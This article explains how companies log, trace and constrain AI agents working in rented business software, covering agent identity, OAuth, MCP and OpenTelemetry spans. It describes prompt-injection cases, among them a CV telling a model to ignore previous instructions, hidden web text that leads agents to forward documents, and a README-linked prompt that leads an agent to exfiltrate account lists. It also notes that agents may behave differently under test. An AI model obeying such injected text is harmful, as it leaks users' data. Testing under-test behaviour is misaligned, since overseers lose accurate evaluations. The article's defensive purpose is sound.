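# Observability and guardrails for AI agents inside and outside enterprise SaaS environments

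## Agents, business software and the company perimeter

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop, so that the model can use other software and act on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, update sales records and write code. Much of this work takes place in software as a service (SaaS), which runs on a vendor's machines and which companies rent and use over the internet. An agent with an account in a SaaS product can do whatever the account permits, at any hour and without supervision. The company therefore needs a record of its agents' actions that is detailed enough to explain mistakes, and a way to stop an action before it takes effect. Engineers call the record-keeping observability and the controls that stop actions guardrails.

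### The loop and the tool call

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users, which fell into 13 groups, and settles on defining an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute, NIST, instead emphasises independence, describing agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision. The NIST project excludes systems that only fetch documents to improve an answer. A chatbot that looks up a help page and summarises it would therefore fall outside the project unless it could also take an action such as cancelling an order.

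Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the agent loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something. If it returns a tool call, Codex carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model first requests a command that prints the file, and it can work from the file's contents only after Codex runs the command and adds the output to the prompt. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

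The model only produces text, and ordinary software carries out the actions it requests. Before an action runs, a program can log the request or refuse it. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), calls the surrounding software the harness. It finds that harnesses in commercial use cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time, and can pause for a person's approval. The harness's control is limited, though. Bolin notes that Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

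### Rented software and the keys to it

A company that rents its customer database controls only the software's settings. It can decide which employees may open which records, but it does not control the servers, the storage or most of what the program can do, and the vendor decides which events the product can log.

An agent needs a way into that product. It could use an employee's password, but if several applications share that password, the employee can't shut out one without changing it and shutting out the rest. OAuth, a standard described in the IETF's draft *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), replaces the password with a token, a digital key with a scope (what its holder may do) and a lifetime. For example, a travel-booking app might hold a token that only lets it read one employee's calendar for an hour. A token can carry a particular user's permissions, which is called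 delegated access, or belong to the agent's own account, which is called own access.

The person granting a token decides how narrow its access is. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, warns of calendar bots that can see everyone's meetings when they need to see only the requesting user's.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Without one, developers must write a separate connection for each new tool. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation project, calls the application the user works in the host, a connector inside it the client, and the program that offers tools and data the server. According to the maintainers' notes on the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's main software kits are downloaded close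 to half a billion times a month. The notes include an example of a complete tool call, which is a request to a tool named "search" with the single argument "otters".

In that version, the request header contains the tool's name, while the arguments stay in the body. A company can route such traffic through a checkpoint called a gateway, which can read the name and allow or refuse the call without opening the body. A gateway that reads only headers can therefore detect that an agent is requesting a refund, but not whether the refund is for £18 or £18,000.

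Everything an agent reads goes into the same prompt as its instructions, which makes it vulnerable to what security engineers call prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. For years, databases were vulnerable to a similar attack, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed this by making the database keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

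David C concludes that the flaw may never go away entirely and that designers should limit the damage it can do. The article passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger.

### Who runs the agent, and whose system it acts on

For AI agents, a company's perimeter encloses the systems whose access rules and logs the company itself administers. This includes its own accounts in SaaS products, even though someone else owns the machines. The perimeter does not depend on physical location. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* starts from companies whose resources are split between their own premises and several clouds, with partners connecting to them from anywhere.

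"Inside" and "outside" can describe either who runs the agent or whose system it acts on. Whoever runs the agent sets its instructions, chooses its tools and can switch it off. The two distinctions combine in four ways.

| | The system is inside the perimeter | The system is outside the perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| **The company runs the agent** | A support agent corrects an address in the company's customer database | A purchasing agent places an order on a supplier's website |
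| **Someone else runs the agent** | Another firm's meeting assistant reads staff calendars with an OAuth token | A courier's agent books a subcontracted driver, passing on an address the company supplied |

A single boundary works only when the company both runs the agent and owns the systems it is working in, or does neither. If the company draws the boundary around the agents it runs, it misses a meeting assistant run by someone else that reads company data all day. If it draws the boundary around its own systems, it loses track of its purchasing agent once the agent reaches a supplier's site, even though the company will have to pay for whatever the agent orders.

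The four combinations also differ in what the company can find out for itself. When its own support agent works in its own database, the company can have a record of the agent's steps and, separately, the database's log of what changed. For the meeting assistant, it has only its own system's log. For the purchasing agent, it has a record of the agent's steps but cannot see what the supplier's system did with them. For the courier's booking, it has neither kind of record, only a contract and whatever the courier chooses to report.

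Booth and colleagues limit their first project to enterprise uses, where they say a company has more control and visibility over both the agents and the systems they access. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. That is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves agents like the meeting assistant with less official guidance than their access to company data warrants.

Agents built into a SaaS product are a harder case. By the test above, the company runs such an agent if it writes the instructions, grants the permissions and can turn the agent off. But the agent's loop still executes on the vendor's machines, and the company sees only the steps that the vendor exposes.

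### Recording, watching, testing and stopping

Five terms often run together in writing on this subject, partly because the same firms sell products for all of them.

Logging means recording events as they happen, such as an account opening a particular record at 10:42. It is the only one of the five that preserves a record of what happened, so an event that nobody logged cannot be recovered later. Monitoring means watching data for signs chosen in advance, such as a failure rate above five per cent. It can alert an engineer while the problem is still happening, which a stored log cannot do.

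Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data what a system did and why, even when nobody planned for the question. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts it with monitoring, which answers only questions chosen before a failure, whereas observability can also answer those that arise afterward. Honeycomb sells observability tools, but the distinction is sound, and an example from Microsoft, which also sells them, shows why it matters for agents. An email agent asks a research agent for information. The research agent fetches a web page containing hidden instructions and returns the text to the email agent, which then forwards sensitive documents to people who should not have them. No call fails and nothing runs slowly, so every health metric stays normal. To find out what happened, an investigator needs to know what text each agent had in its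 prompt at each step and where that text came from.

A company can therefore keep enormous logs and still have poor observability if they record every tool call but not what the agent read that led to it. A large volume of logs can even make observability worse. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that agent logs tend to be long, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract anything useful from them.

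Evaluation before release means running the agent on prepared tasks, for instance several hundred sample emails, some of them with hidden instructions. Only evaluation can find a fault before any customer meets it. It covers the situations the testers thought of, and the same six-agency guidance adds the awkward point that agents may behave differently when they are under test. (Microsoft counts evaluation as a part of observability, since teams can also score live runs. A test before release has a different use, because it can still prevent the release.)

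Of the five safeguards, only guardrails change what happens to a live request. A content guardrail checks the text going into or out of a model, and an action guardrail allows, blocks, limits or holds an action before it takes effect. A rule that no agent may delete a customer record works even if nobody knows why the model requested the deletion. However, the rule does not explain the request or stop harmful actions that its author did not foresee.

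### A refund for £180

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent in its rented customer database. A customer emails to say that a coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the email, looks up the order, issues a £180 refund through a payments product and asks a courier company's agent to collect the parcel. Each of these routine steps can fail in a different way.

**Reading the email.** Anyone can write to a support address, so the message may come from someone other than the customer, or may contain hidden text telling the agent to send the money elsewhere. An attack can reach the agent without involving any outside agent, because the email's text comes from outside the perimeter even though the agent and the database are both inside it. The rule that an agent reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges is hard to apply here. A stranger has no right to issue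 refunds, so under the rule the agent shouldn't be able to issue them either, but its job is to read such emails and issue refunds.

When the agent looks up an order, it may pick the wrong one, or an old one that the shop has already refunded. Its token may also open every customer's record when the task needs only one. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which a company adds another firm's scheduling component to a support-ticket agent without checking what access the component needs. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only once, at start-up. From there the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

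**Issuing the refund.** The agent may refund the wrong amount or refund a customer who doesn't qualify. If the payments product is slow to confirm, the agent may try again and pay twice. A refund engineered by an attacker may look normal in the records because the agent used its own valid credentials. The same guidance gives the example of an attacker who manipulates a procurement agent into approving payments, which takes longer to detect because the audit logs appear legitimate.

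**Asking the courier's agent.** The shop's support agent is now acting on a system the shop does not administer, and it may share more than the courier needs, such as the customer's whole complaint history. The courier's agent may confirm a collection that never takes place. Its reply is also outside text that enters the support agent's prompt, as the customer's email did, and it can contain instructions.

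Afterwards the evidence is in four places: the record of the agent's steps, the customer database's log, the payments product's log and the courier's own files. The shop has no right to open the courier's files. The other three may not share an order number or any other identifier, so if the customer writes again in a month to say the money never came, someone may have to match the records by hand, using time and amount.

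## Knowing which agents exist and who answers for them

The shop that refunded the coffee machine knows that it runs a support agent, but a larger company may not know about all of its agents. Employees install agents on their laptops, departments switch on agents inside software they already subscribe to, and developers build more on cloud platforms. A company has to know that an agent exists before it can decide what to record about it or when to stop it.

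### Inventory, identity, ownership and authority

An inventory lists the agents in use, where each one runs and what it can reach. An identity is a unique identifier for a single agent, backed by a credential that proves a request comes from it. Ownership means that a named person answers for the agent and can change it or switch it off. Authority covers what the agent may do and on whose behalf. An agent can have any of these without the others, unlike a new employee, who gets a personnel record, a login, a manager and a job description in the same week.

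*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) uses a hypothetical procurement agent to show how this goes wrong. A team on a tight deadline gives the agent an existing service account (an account for a program instead of a person) with broad purchasing permissions. The agent reads purchase requests by email and raises orders unattended. Two weeks later, auditors find contracts awarded without competition and renewals at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The company knew about the agent, which had more than enough authority. But the agent had no named sponsor, and it had no identity of its own because it used an account made for something else.

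An agent can also have an identifier that distinguishes it from other agents but doesn't show who runs it. MCP adopted dynamic client registration, which lets any application sign itself up with a server and receive credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in, calls this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

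An agent may be able to delete a database that it only needs to read, even if it has an inventory entry, its own credential and a conscientious owner. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, NIST expects over-broad access to be more dangerous with agents than it already is with people. An agent working from a loose instruction may try several routes to its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. A reader commented under the post that a company can know every identity and have validly granted every permission, and still lose track of whether the agent is doing what anyone intended. Identity controls are therefore not enough, and companies also need checks on individual actions.

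### What delegated access and own access leave in the log

Suppose Priya, a support manager, wants an agent to merge duplicate customer records. With delegated access, the agent sends her to the company's sign-in service, where she logs in and sees which permissions the agent is requesting. Once she approves, the service issues the agent a token. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the customer database checks that the request falls within both the token's scope and Priya's own permissions. South notes that this process requires two separate checks, one to confirm the agent's identity and another to confirm the user's identity and that she meant to delegate.

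With own access, an agent runs without a user signing in. An administrator creates an account for the agent, sets its permissions and issues a credential, which the agent uses whenever it runs. An agent that sorts support tickets overnight needs own access because nobody is available to approve anything.

Priya could also take a shortcut and give the agent her password. The database then could not distinguish the agent from Priya, which identity specialists call impersonation. NIST reports that people have quickly got into the habit of giving agents their personal and work credentials.

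| How the agent gets in | What the database's log can show | Where an investigator starts |
|---|---|---|
| With Priya's password | Priya merged two records | Priya, even if she never saw the change |
| Delegated access, with the agent identified | The records agent merged two records for Priya | Priya for the instruction, the agent's owner for its behaviour |
| Own access | The records agent merged two records | The agent's owner, if the inventory names one |

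If the agent merges the records of two customers who share a name, the log entry under Priya's password is evidence against her. Neither she nor the company can prove whether she or the agent did it. The log lacks non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it. NIST singles out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that depend on non-repudiation. Its remedy is to give every agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates the agent.

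The option in the middle row of the table is the best of the three for work a particular person requested, but a product may not support it. Some logs have a field for the user but none for the agent. A buyer can check this in ten minutes by connecting a test agent, having it change a record and reading the log entry.

Giving an agent its own access creates a different problem when several people share the agent. An agent in a team's chat channel might have an account that can open the payroll file. If a junior employee asks it for the average salary in a department of two people, the agent may answer correctly and reveal something the employee had no right to see. Booth and colleagues raise a version of this problem in their February 2026 paper. They ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. South found in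 2025 that no widely used protocol supported agents serving several people with different permissions. Using the asker's delegated access for each question would help, but the agent would then need to keep one person's answers out of the next person's conversation.

Some agents switch between the two kinds of access. A sales agent might update forecasts overnight from its own account and draft emails for a particular salesperson during the day. A single label in the inventory can't cover both, so the log has to record which kind of access the agent used for each action.

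An agent's identity can also be lost before its request reaches the system that makes the change. When an agent works through an MCP server, the server makes its own request to the final product, such as Salesforce or GitHub. As of October 2025, according to South, MCP had not fully standardised how the server should identify itself to the product, and many developers wrote their own solutions. If the server uses one shared account, the product's log will record every change under the server's name, even if the agent identified itself to the server.

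An agent's credential may be weak evidence of who used it. Many agents carry an API key, a fixed string that gives a program access, or a long-lived token that works for anyone who holds it. NIST observes that people often leave these in configuration files and logs where others can read them. A log entry then identifies the credential but not who used it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces the problem by requiring the sender to prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a stolen token alone is useless. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens.

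### Finding agents that nobody registered

An agent is unmanaged if employees use it for company work and the responsible teams have neither registered nor approved it. There are five main places to look for such agents, and each leaves a different gap.

A vendor's registry lists the agents built on that vendor's platform, often with their creators and permissions. It is the easiest source to use and, for those agents, the most reliable. An agent built elsewhere won't appear unless someone adds it or the vendor connects to the other platform. The registry may also include agents that nobody has run for months, so its total can overstate how many are active.

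Sign-in records show which agents received a token through the company's sign-in service. If forty employees have granted a note-taking agent access to their calendars, the records show each grant. But an agent using an employee's password looks like the employee, and an agent using an API key created inside a SaaS product may never go through the sign-in service.

Device scanning finds agents that run on laptops, including those that have never requested a token. The scanner relies on rules to recognize agents, and new agents appear faster than anyone can write rules for them. It also has to be installed on the machine, so it can't detect an employee pasting customer data into an agent on a home computer, or an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers.

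Network traffic can show a laptop connecting to a model provider hundreds of times in an hour. That pattern suggests an agent, but a busy person using a chatbot can produce a similar one, and encryption usually hides the content that would distinguish the two. Traffic between two SaaS vendors never crosses the company's network, and a model running on the laptop itself may produce no outside traffic.

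The telemetry that a company's own applications already emit sometimes includes model calls and tool names. Searching it can reveal an agent that a development team built into an internal application and forgot to report. The search finds only agents in software that someone has set up to emit this data, and employees who install unapproved agents rarely set this up.

Comparing the lists is more useful than relying on any one of them. An agent that appears in network traffic but not in the registry is worth investigating. The comparison takes work because the same agent may have a friendly name in the registry, a string of characters in the sign-in records and a program name on the laptop. Without a shared identifier, a company can easily count one agent three times and miss another.

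### Agent 365 and a rival

Microsoft's Agent 365 combines several of these methods. It gives each agent an identity, the Entra Agent ID, in the same system that manages employees' logins. According to Microsoft, its registry covers agents with such an ID, agents that the customer registers, and unmanaged agents, which Microsoft calls "shadow agents". Agent 365 became generally available to commercial customers on 1 May 2026, but many of the features announced that day were not yet finished. The table follows Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, the release announcement.

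| Feature | Status on 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Managing agents with delegated access | Released |
| Managing agents that work behind the scenes with own access | Released |
| Managing agents that join team workflows with own access | Public preview |
| Network controls for Copilot Studio agents and agents on employees' devices | Released |
| Automatic listing of agents on Amazon's Bedrock and Google Cloud | Public preview |
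| Starting, stopping and deleting those cloud agents | Promised "soon" |
| Finding OpenClaw agents on Windows devices | Early-access customers only |
| Mapping what each local agent can reach | Preview planned for June 2026 |
| Blocking a local agent while it is misbehaving | Preview planned for June 2026 |

The gaps are widest on employees' own machines. At first, the device search covered only one local agent, OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that people install themselves. Microsoft said it would add GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code, two widely used coding agents. The search worked only on Windows, so it could not find agents on Macs. Customers could also use Intune, Microsoft's device-management product, to block "common ways" of running OpenClaw, though this may not cover every method.

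From the first day, any customer could restrict which websites agents on employees' devices connected to, but only early-access customers could get a list of the OpenClaw agents on those devices. Releasing the network controls first may make sense for a company worried about data leaving, since they work even on agents that nobody has identified yet.

The planned map of local agents was the more ambitious feature. For each agent, it would show the device, the configured MCP servers, the associated identities and the cloud resources those identities could reach. A security team could then see that an apparently harmless assistant on a laptop had a route to the production database.

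A buyer should check the status of each feature separately. An overview in Microsoft's documentation describes all of Agent 365 as a preview for members of Frontier, its early-access programme, which contradicts the release announcement. Microsoft's partners also sell help with working out which agents exist, who owns them and where they run, which suggests that software isn't enough on its own. Software can find an agent on a laptop, but someone still has to ask the laptop's user what the agent is for and who will look after it.

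Okta, which sells sign-in and identity software, approaches the problem through accounts and permissions. Its *AI Identity Security Readiness Cheat Sheet* (2026) advises companies to limit agents to authorised resources and actions, check those limits at each request, and require human approval for riskier actions. TechRadar's *AI security is identity security* describes an Okta product that looks for risky service accounts and another that logs agents' activity. The search for service accounts suits companies whose agents mostly have their own accounts, and it would probably have flagged Bradshaw's procurement agent. It can't find an agent that uses an employee's session, because that agent has no service account. Microsoft has an advantage in finding such agents because it also supplies the operating system and device-management software, at least for customers who use both.

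### NIST's work on agent identity

The February 2026 paper by Booth and colleagues sets out a planned project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, and consists largely of questions. It asks what information an agent's identity should contain, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how a company can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The project has five areas of interest:

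- telling agents apart from people
- managing what agents may do
- linking agents to the users who delegate to them
- logging agents' actions against their identities
- tracking where prompts and data came from

The last of these goes beyond ordinary identity management because it would let a system treat a payment request differently if a stranger's email had prompted it.

The paper starts from existing standards. Besides OAuth and MCP, its candidates include SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems at once. The intended result is a practice guide with worked examples that NIST would build in its laboratories from commercial products. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

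NIST's August post drew on those responses and on conversations with industry. It warns against sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under employees' local accounts, and asking people for approval so often that they click "allow" without reading. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October with design principles. Companies cannot be certified against either blog post.

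NIST calls existing standards the foundation for future agent protocols, but several readers disagreed in the comments under the August post. One, from Hushmesh, argued that an agent's trustworthiness depends on everyone who runs its infrastructure and manages its keys, and that current protocols give outsiders no way to verify any of this. Hushmesh is working on an alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this view. According to South, existing OAuth methods work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and acts while the user is present. They may fall short when it crosses between organisations, works long after the user has gone or serves several people at once. On that account, NIST is right about most agent activity inside a company's systems, and its critics have a stronger case outside them.

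### Three cases that strain the definitions

An agent can work in Priya's browser after she has logged in to the customer database, clicking buttons and filling in forms as she would. It uses the session the database issued to Priya that morning, so it has no identity that the database can recognise, and it can do everything she can do on screen. South warns that agents of this kind bypass the authorisation controls built for programs, because they never request a token with a limited scope. A device scan might add the agent to the inventory, but nobody could separate its clicks from Priya's in the database's log.

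The company can forbid such agents or run them in a separate environment. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. Microsoft's preview of Windows 365 for Agents, which in May 2026 covered only the United States, offered cloud PCs where agents could use applications under managed identities. A cheaper option is a separate browser profile with its own, more limited account, but it won't help if Priya finds it inconvenient and goes back to her own profile. NIST similarly says that the secure option has to be the easy one for consumers.

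An invoicing agent might start forty copies of itself, each of which checks one supplier's account and shuts down three minutes later. An inventory that refreshes every hour may miss all forty. If it does record them, it soon fills with agents that no longer exist. It makes more sense for the inventory to list the parent agent, which has a lasting purpose and an owner. The log, however, needs to distinguish between the copies. If all forty share the parent's credential and one changes the wrong bank details, nobody can tell from the log which one did it, or cut off that copy without stopping the other thirty-nine.

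Each copy should therefore have its own credential, which names the parent, covers a single supplier and expires when the task ends. NIST finds that companies commonly deploy short-lived agents but don't always realise that the credentials should be short-lived too. Narrowing permissions each time one agent starts another is harder. South reports that chains of agents lack clear ways to do this. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to pass the limits of the original authorisation down the chain. The cost of extra identities depends on the vendor's pricing. Microsoft charges $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, so forty more copies under the same owner would not by themselves require forty more licences.

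Finally, Priya leaves the company. If her agent has delegated access, closing her account should cut it off, although a token that the database accepts without checking her account may keep working until it expires. Once the agent loses access, duplicate records pile up again, perhaps for months before anyone notices. If the agent has its own account, it keeps merging records, and the inventory still lists Priya as its contact. Government guidance summarised by Enterprise Security Tech calls such agents "orphaned agents" and warns that they can keep broad permissions and give attackers an unnoticed way in.

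The inventory needs a link to personnel records so that a departure triggers a review of every agent that person owned. SCIM could then remove an unwanted agent's accounts from several products at once. If nobody can explain an agent's purpose, suspending it for a week is a reasonable test, since anyone who depends on it will probably complain. Suspension is too risky for an agent that pays suppliers, so that kind of agent should have a deputy owner from the start.

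## Recording an agent's steps as a trace

If the customer with the broken coffee machine writes again to say the refund never arrived, the shop can start by checking its own record of what the agent did. Engineers usually keep this record as a trace, which links all the steps of one task. Each step is recorded as a span, with a start time and an end time. All spans in a task share a trace ID, a long random string. Each span also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span for the step that started it. Only the span for the whole task has no parent. A program can use these IDs to rebuild the task as a tree, even when the spans arrive out of order from several machines.

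### The refund as a span tree

The tree below shows the refund using the span names in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for telemetry, so that different monitoring products can read the same data. The times and token counts are illustrative. (A token is a short piece of text, roughly four characters of English, and model providers usually charge by the token.)

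```
invoke_agent refund-support             0.0–14.6 s
├── chat support-model                  0.0–1.8 s    2,140 in    46 out
├── execute_tool look_up_order          1.8–2.2 s
├── chat support-model                  2.2–4.3 s    2,610 in    58 out
├── execute_tool issue_refund           4.3–7.4 s
├── chat support-model                  7.4–9.2 s    2,790 in    83 out
├── execute_tool request_collection     9.2–12.4 s
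└── chat support-model                 12.4–14.6 s   3,050 in   120 out
```

The `invoke_agent` span covers the whole task, each `chat` span is one call to the model, and each `execute_tool` span is one tool call. The input grows from 2,140 to 3,050 tokens because each model call includes the whole prompt so far. The shop therefore pays for 10,590 input tokens in total, though its provider may discount repeated text.

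Some faults are visible in the tree itself. If the agent had issued the refund twice because the payments product was slow to confirm, there would be two `issue_refund` spans. But if it had refunded the wrong order, the tree would have the same shape and every span would be marked successful. Only the content of the calls would show the mistake. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, gives a similar example from programming, where a coding agent's build can finish normally and still produce software full of bugs.

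Traces are most useful when several agents share a task. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which one agent routes questions to others that query data and draw charts. Engineers can use its traces to find the cause of a wrong answer, which might be the choice of agent, a tool's result or the model's reply. However, each agent writes its own log, so engineers have to join several logs to follow one request.

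Passing the trace ID along with each request avoids this work. *Traccia* (2026), a design for a monitoring platform, does so with W3C Trace Context, a standard set of HTTP headers. The same method works for MCP. Without it, an agent and an MCP server produce two unconnected traces, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). If both pass the context on, the server's span appears under the agent's, and the shop can see how much of the 3.1 seconds spent on `issue_refund` was spent in the server itself. The courier is a different company and may not accept the shop's trace ID or share its own spans.

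### Which fields a span must carry

OpenTelemetry gives every field a requirement level. The table lists the main fields for the three kinds of span in the refund.

| Level | `invoke_agent` and `chat` | `execute_tool` |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation name, model provider | Operation name |
| Required in some cases | Error type if the step failed; requested model and conversation ID if available; for `invoke_agent`, also the agent's name, ID and version | Error type if the step failed |
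| Recommended | Token counts, the model that actually answered, the reason it stopped | Tool name, tool call ID |
| Opt-in | System instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions | Arguments and result |

A span can meet the requirements and still lack information a company needs. A default trace omits the arguments of `issue_refund`, so it shows that the agent issued a refund but not that the amount was £180. Token counts are recommended but not required, so a company that wants to track spending can't assume they will be there. None of the listed fields identifies the person for whom the agent acted, which a good access log would include, so a company that uses delegated access has to add its own field for this.

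Message content is often large and sensitive, so recording it is opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives three reasons for this default: storage cost, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. For example, an engineer investigating a slow payment needs the timings but doesn't need to read a customer's complaint.

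Developers can leave content out, put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry suggests the second option mainly for systems that are not yet in production, and recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or large amounts of data. Separate storage can have its own access rules, whereas anyone who can read the trace can read text on its spans. But the specification doesn't define a common format for the reference yet, and has only a note to write one, so a monitoring product may not be able to follow another product's links.

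*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) offers a compromise in which spans can carry a short preview of the prompt or a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text. Changing a single character changes the hash, and a long prompt can't practically be recovered from it. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that the model received exactly a given prompt, but only if a copy of that prompt was kept somewhere else.

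### An unfinished standard

OpenTelemetry's April 2026 specification marks the conventions for generative AI as "Development", so names and structures can still change. Trade pages can make the conventions sound finished. Business Tech Navigator, for instance, describes them as a release that establishes a single, vendor-neutral framework. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, however, notes that stability varies by section.

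Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, checked the project's repository on 21 August and found the conventions still in Development, with no official release. Wang was writing for TrueFoundry, which advertises that its gateway exports data in this format and so would have good reason to announce a finished standard. In June OpenTelemetry moved the conventions from its main repository to a new one, and it marked the old copies as deprecated only because of the move. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now contains only a notice of the move.

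A company can use the conventions before they are final, but it should expect breaking changes. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name finds nothing in data that uses the new one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells existing recording software to keep using its old version unless someone changes a setting, so two agents in the same company can use different names for the same field. Wang advises companies to pin the version they use and test what their software emits. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can run such tests. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), the project has been testing whether agents can write the recording code, with Weaver checking the output and engineers reviewing it.

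### Recording inside the agent, under it or beside it

A company can record an agent's steps in the agent's code, in the operating system it runs on, or at a proxy, a program that relays the agent's network traffic.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) takes the first approach, using a Python package that wraps each of the agent's public methods in a small recording function. When the agent calls `issue_refund`, the wrapper writes a start event with a summary of the arguments, runs the method, and writes a second event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on, so the agent behaves as it would have without the recording.

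AgentTrace sorts what it records into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds method calls and their timing. The cognitive surface holds prompts, the model's replies and any reasoning it writes out. The contextual surface holds exchanges with outside systems such as databases, files and web services. For the refund, the three surfaces would hold the call to `issue_refund`, the model's stated reason for the refund and the request to the payments product, all under one trace ID.

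This design is sensible, but AlSayyad and colleagues report no experiments. They describe the overhead as low without measuring it, and they don't test whether the records help anyone find a fault faster. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), an OpenTelemetry tracer added 0.1 per cent to the time each request took, which suggests that recording in code can have low overhead. AgentTrace's overhead could be higher because it wraps every public method by default.

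AgentTrace also lets the agent continue if recording fails. That is the right choice for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but a company may prefer that an agent that pays out money stop, since a full disk could otherwise leave refunds unrecorded.

Tracing code inside an agent can't record what happens outside the agent's process. If a coding agent runs a script, the trace shows the command and its result, but not the files the script opened or the addresses it contacted. To close this gap, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records activity at the operating system level. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One program reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the encryption library, where the text is still readable. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections.

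AgentSight then infers which model reply led to which action. It follows the chain of processes from the agent to the programs it started, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matches file names, web addresses and commands in the reply against those in the action. A second language model assesses whether the combined record looks suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight increased the running time by 3.4 per cent for studying a code repository, 4.9 per cent for writing code and 0.4 per cent for compiling a project. Three runs are few for an agent whose running time varies anyway, but the slowdown appears modest.

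Three case studies provide the evidence that AgentSight can diagnose problems. In one, an agent was told to build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, using a command that looked like part of the build. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the sequence as an attack. In the other two, AgentSight found an agent that kept repeating the same failed search and a team of six agents that delayed each other by locking files. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight misses an attack or raises a false alarm, so the cases show that it can find such problems but not how reliably.

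Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that AgentSight's matching fails when an action happens later or in a process that the agent did not start. For example, an agent might write a script at noon and have the system's scheduler run it at midnight. AgentLoupe labels the file itself, so that whatever later uses the file can be traced back to the original exchange with the model. Its average overhead is below 8 per cent, and the evidence that it helps diagnose problems again comes from case studies.

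eBPF tools for more routine uses are more mature. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of its own eBPF recorder, which collects request rates, errors and delays from Linux applications without changes to their source code.

A proxy is often the only choice when a company can't change the agent's code or install anything beneath it. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a benchmark study, used proxies and hooks in the agents' sandboxes to trace closed products such as Codex and Claude Code. A proxy records only the traffic that goes through it. Wang concedes that a gateway, TrueFoundry's own product, does not provide a complete agent trace, because it misses local planning, local tools and any call that takes another route. None of these works measures the delay a proxy adds, so buyers would have to measure it themselves.

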